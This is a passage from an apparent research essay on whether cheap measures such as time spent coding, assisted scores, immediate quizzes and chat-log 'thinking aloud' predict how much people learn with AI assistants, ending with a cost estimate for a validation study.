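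Time spent working can also mislead if it is used to judge who learned the most. In the Trio experiment, the group without AI spent more time actively coding and scored higher on the quiz. But within each group, people who spent more time coding scored lower. Shen and Tamkin attribute this to experienced programmers needing less time.

Assisted scores can be worse than no information. Among the Othello players, their correlation with unassisted scores was −0.31.

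An immediate quiz is probably the best of the measures that are easy to run, but it is still doubtful. In the coding-agent experiment, students' scores on the earlier web programming quiz, together with which tool they had used, explained only 5% of the variance in extension scores. Adding the quality of their first game and their answers to the twelve questions raised this to 34% according to the paper's text, or 22% according to a chart caption. But students started the extension straight after those questions, so these figures don't show how well the answers predict performance after a delay. Choosing a method by same-day test results would have meant choosing the worse one in Roediger and Karpicke's experiment, though not at Middlebury.

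Chat logs cost almost nothing to collect. Li and colleagues found a link between thinking aloud and later performance in the Connect Four experiment, then found it again in Othello, which makes it less likely to be a fluke. In Connect Four, people who later played well alone had given some reasoning in 8.6% of their requests for a solution, compared with 1.4% for those who played badly. But the correlation in Othello was 0.36, so thinking aloud accounts for only about 13% of the variation in later performance.

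The labels are also noisy. Language models sorted the messages, and in a blind check they agreed moderately with a human on which ones counted as thinking aloud (kappa 0.62). The category includes messages in which players named a square and asked whether it was any good, which often work as requests for the answer. The odds that the assistant replied with the best move were almost seven times as high after these messages as after other thinking aloud.

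To find out whether a cheap measure is good enough, researchers would have to test many assistants with both that measure and a delayed test, then compare the rankings. Two or three assistants would be too few, because the rankings could easily agree by chance. With ten assistants, 492 people for each and two one-hour sessions at $15 an hour, paying the participants would cost $147,600. That is as much as the delayed comparison of two groups of developers, but this study could also show whether the gains of simulated students predict those of real students.
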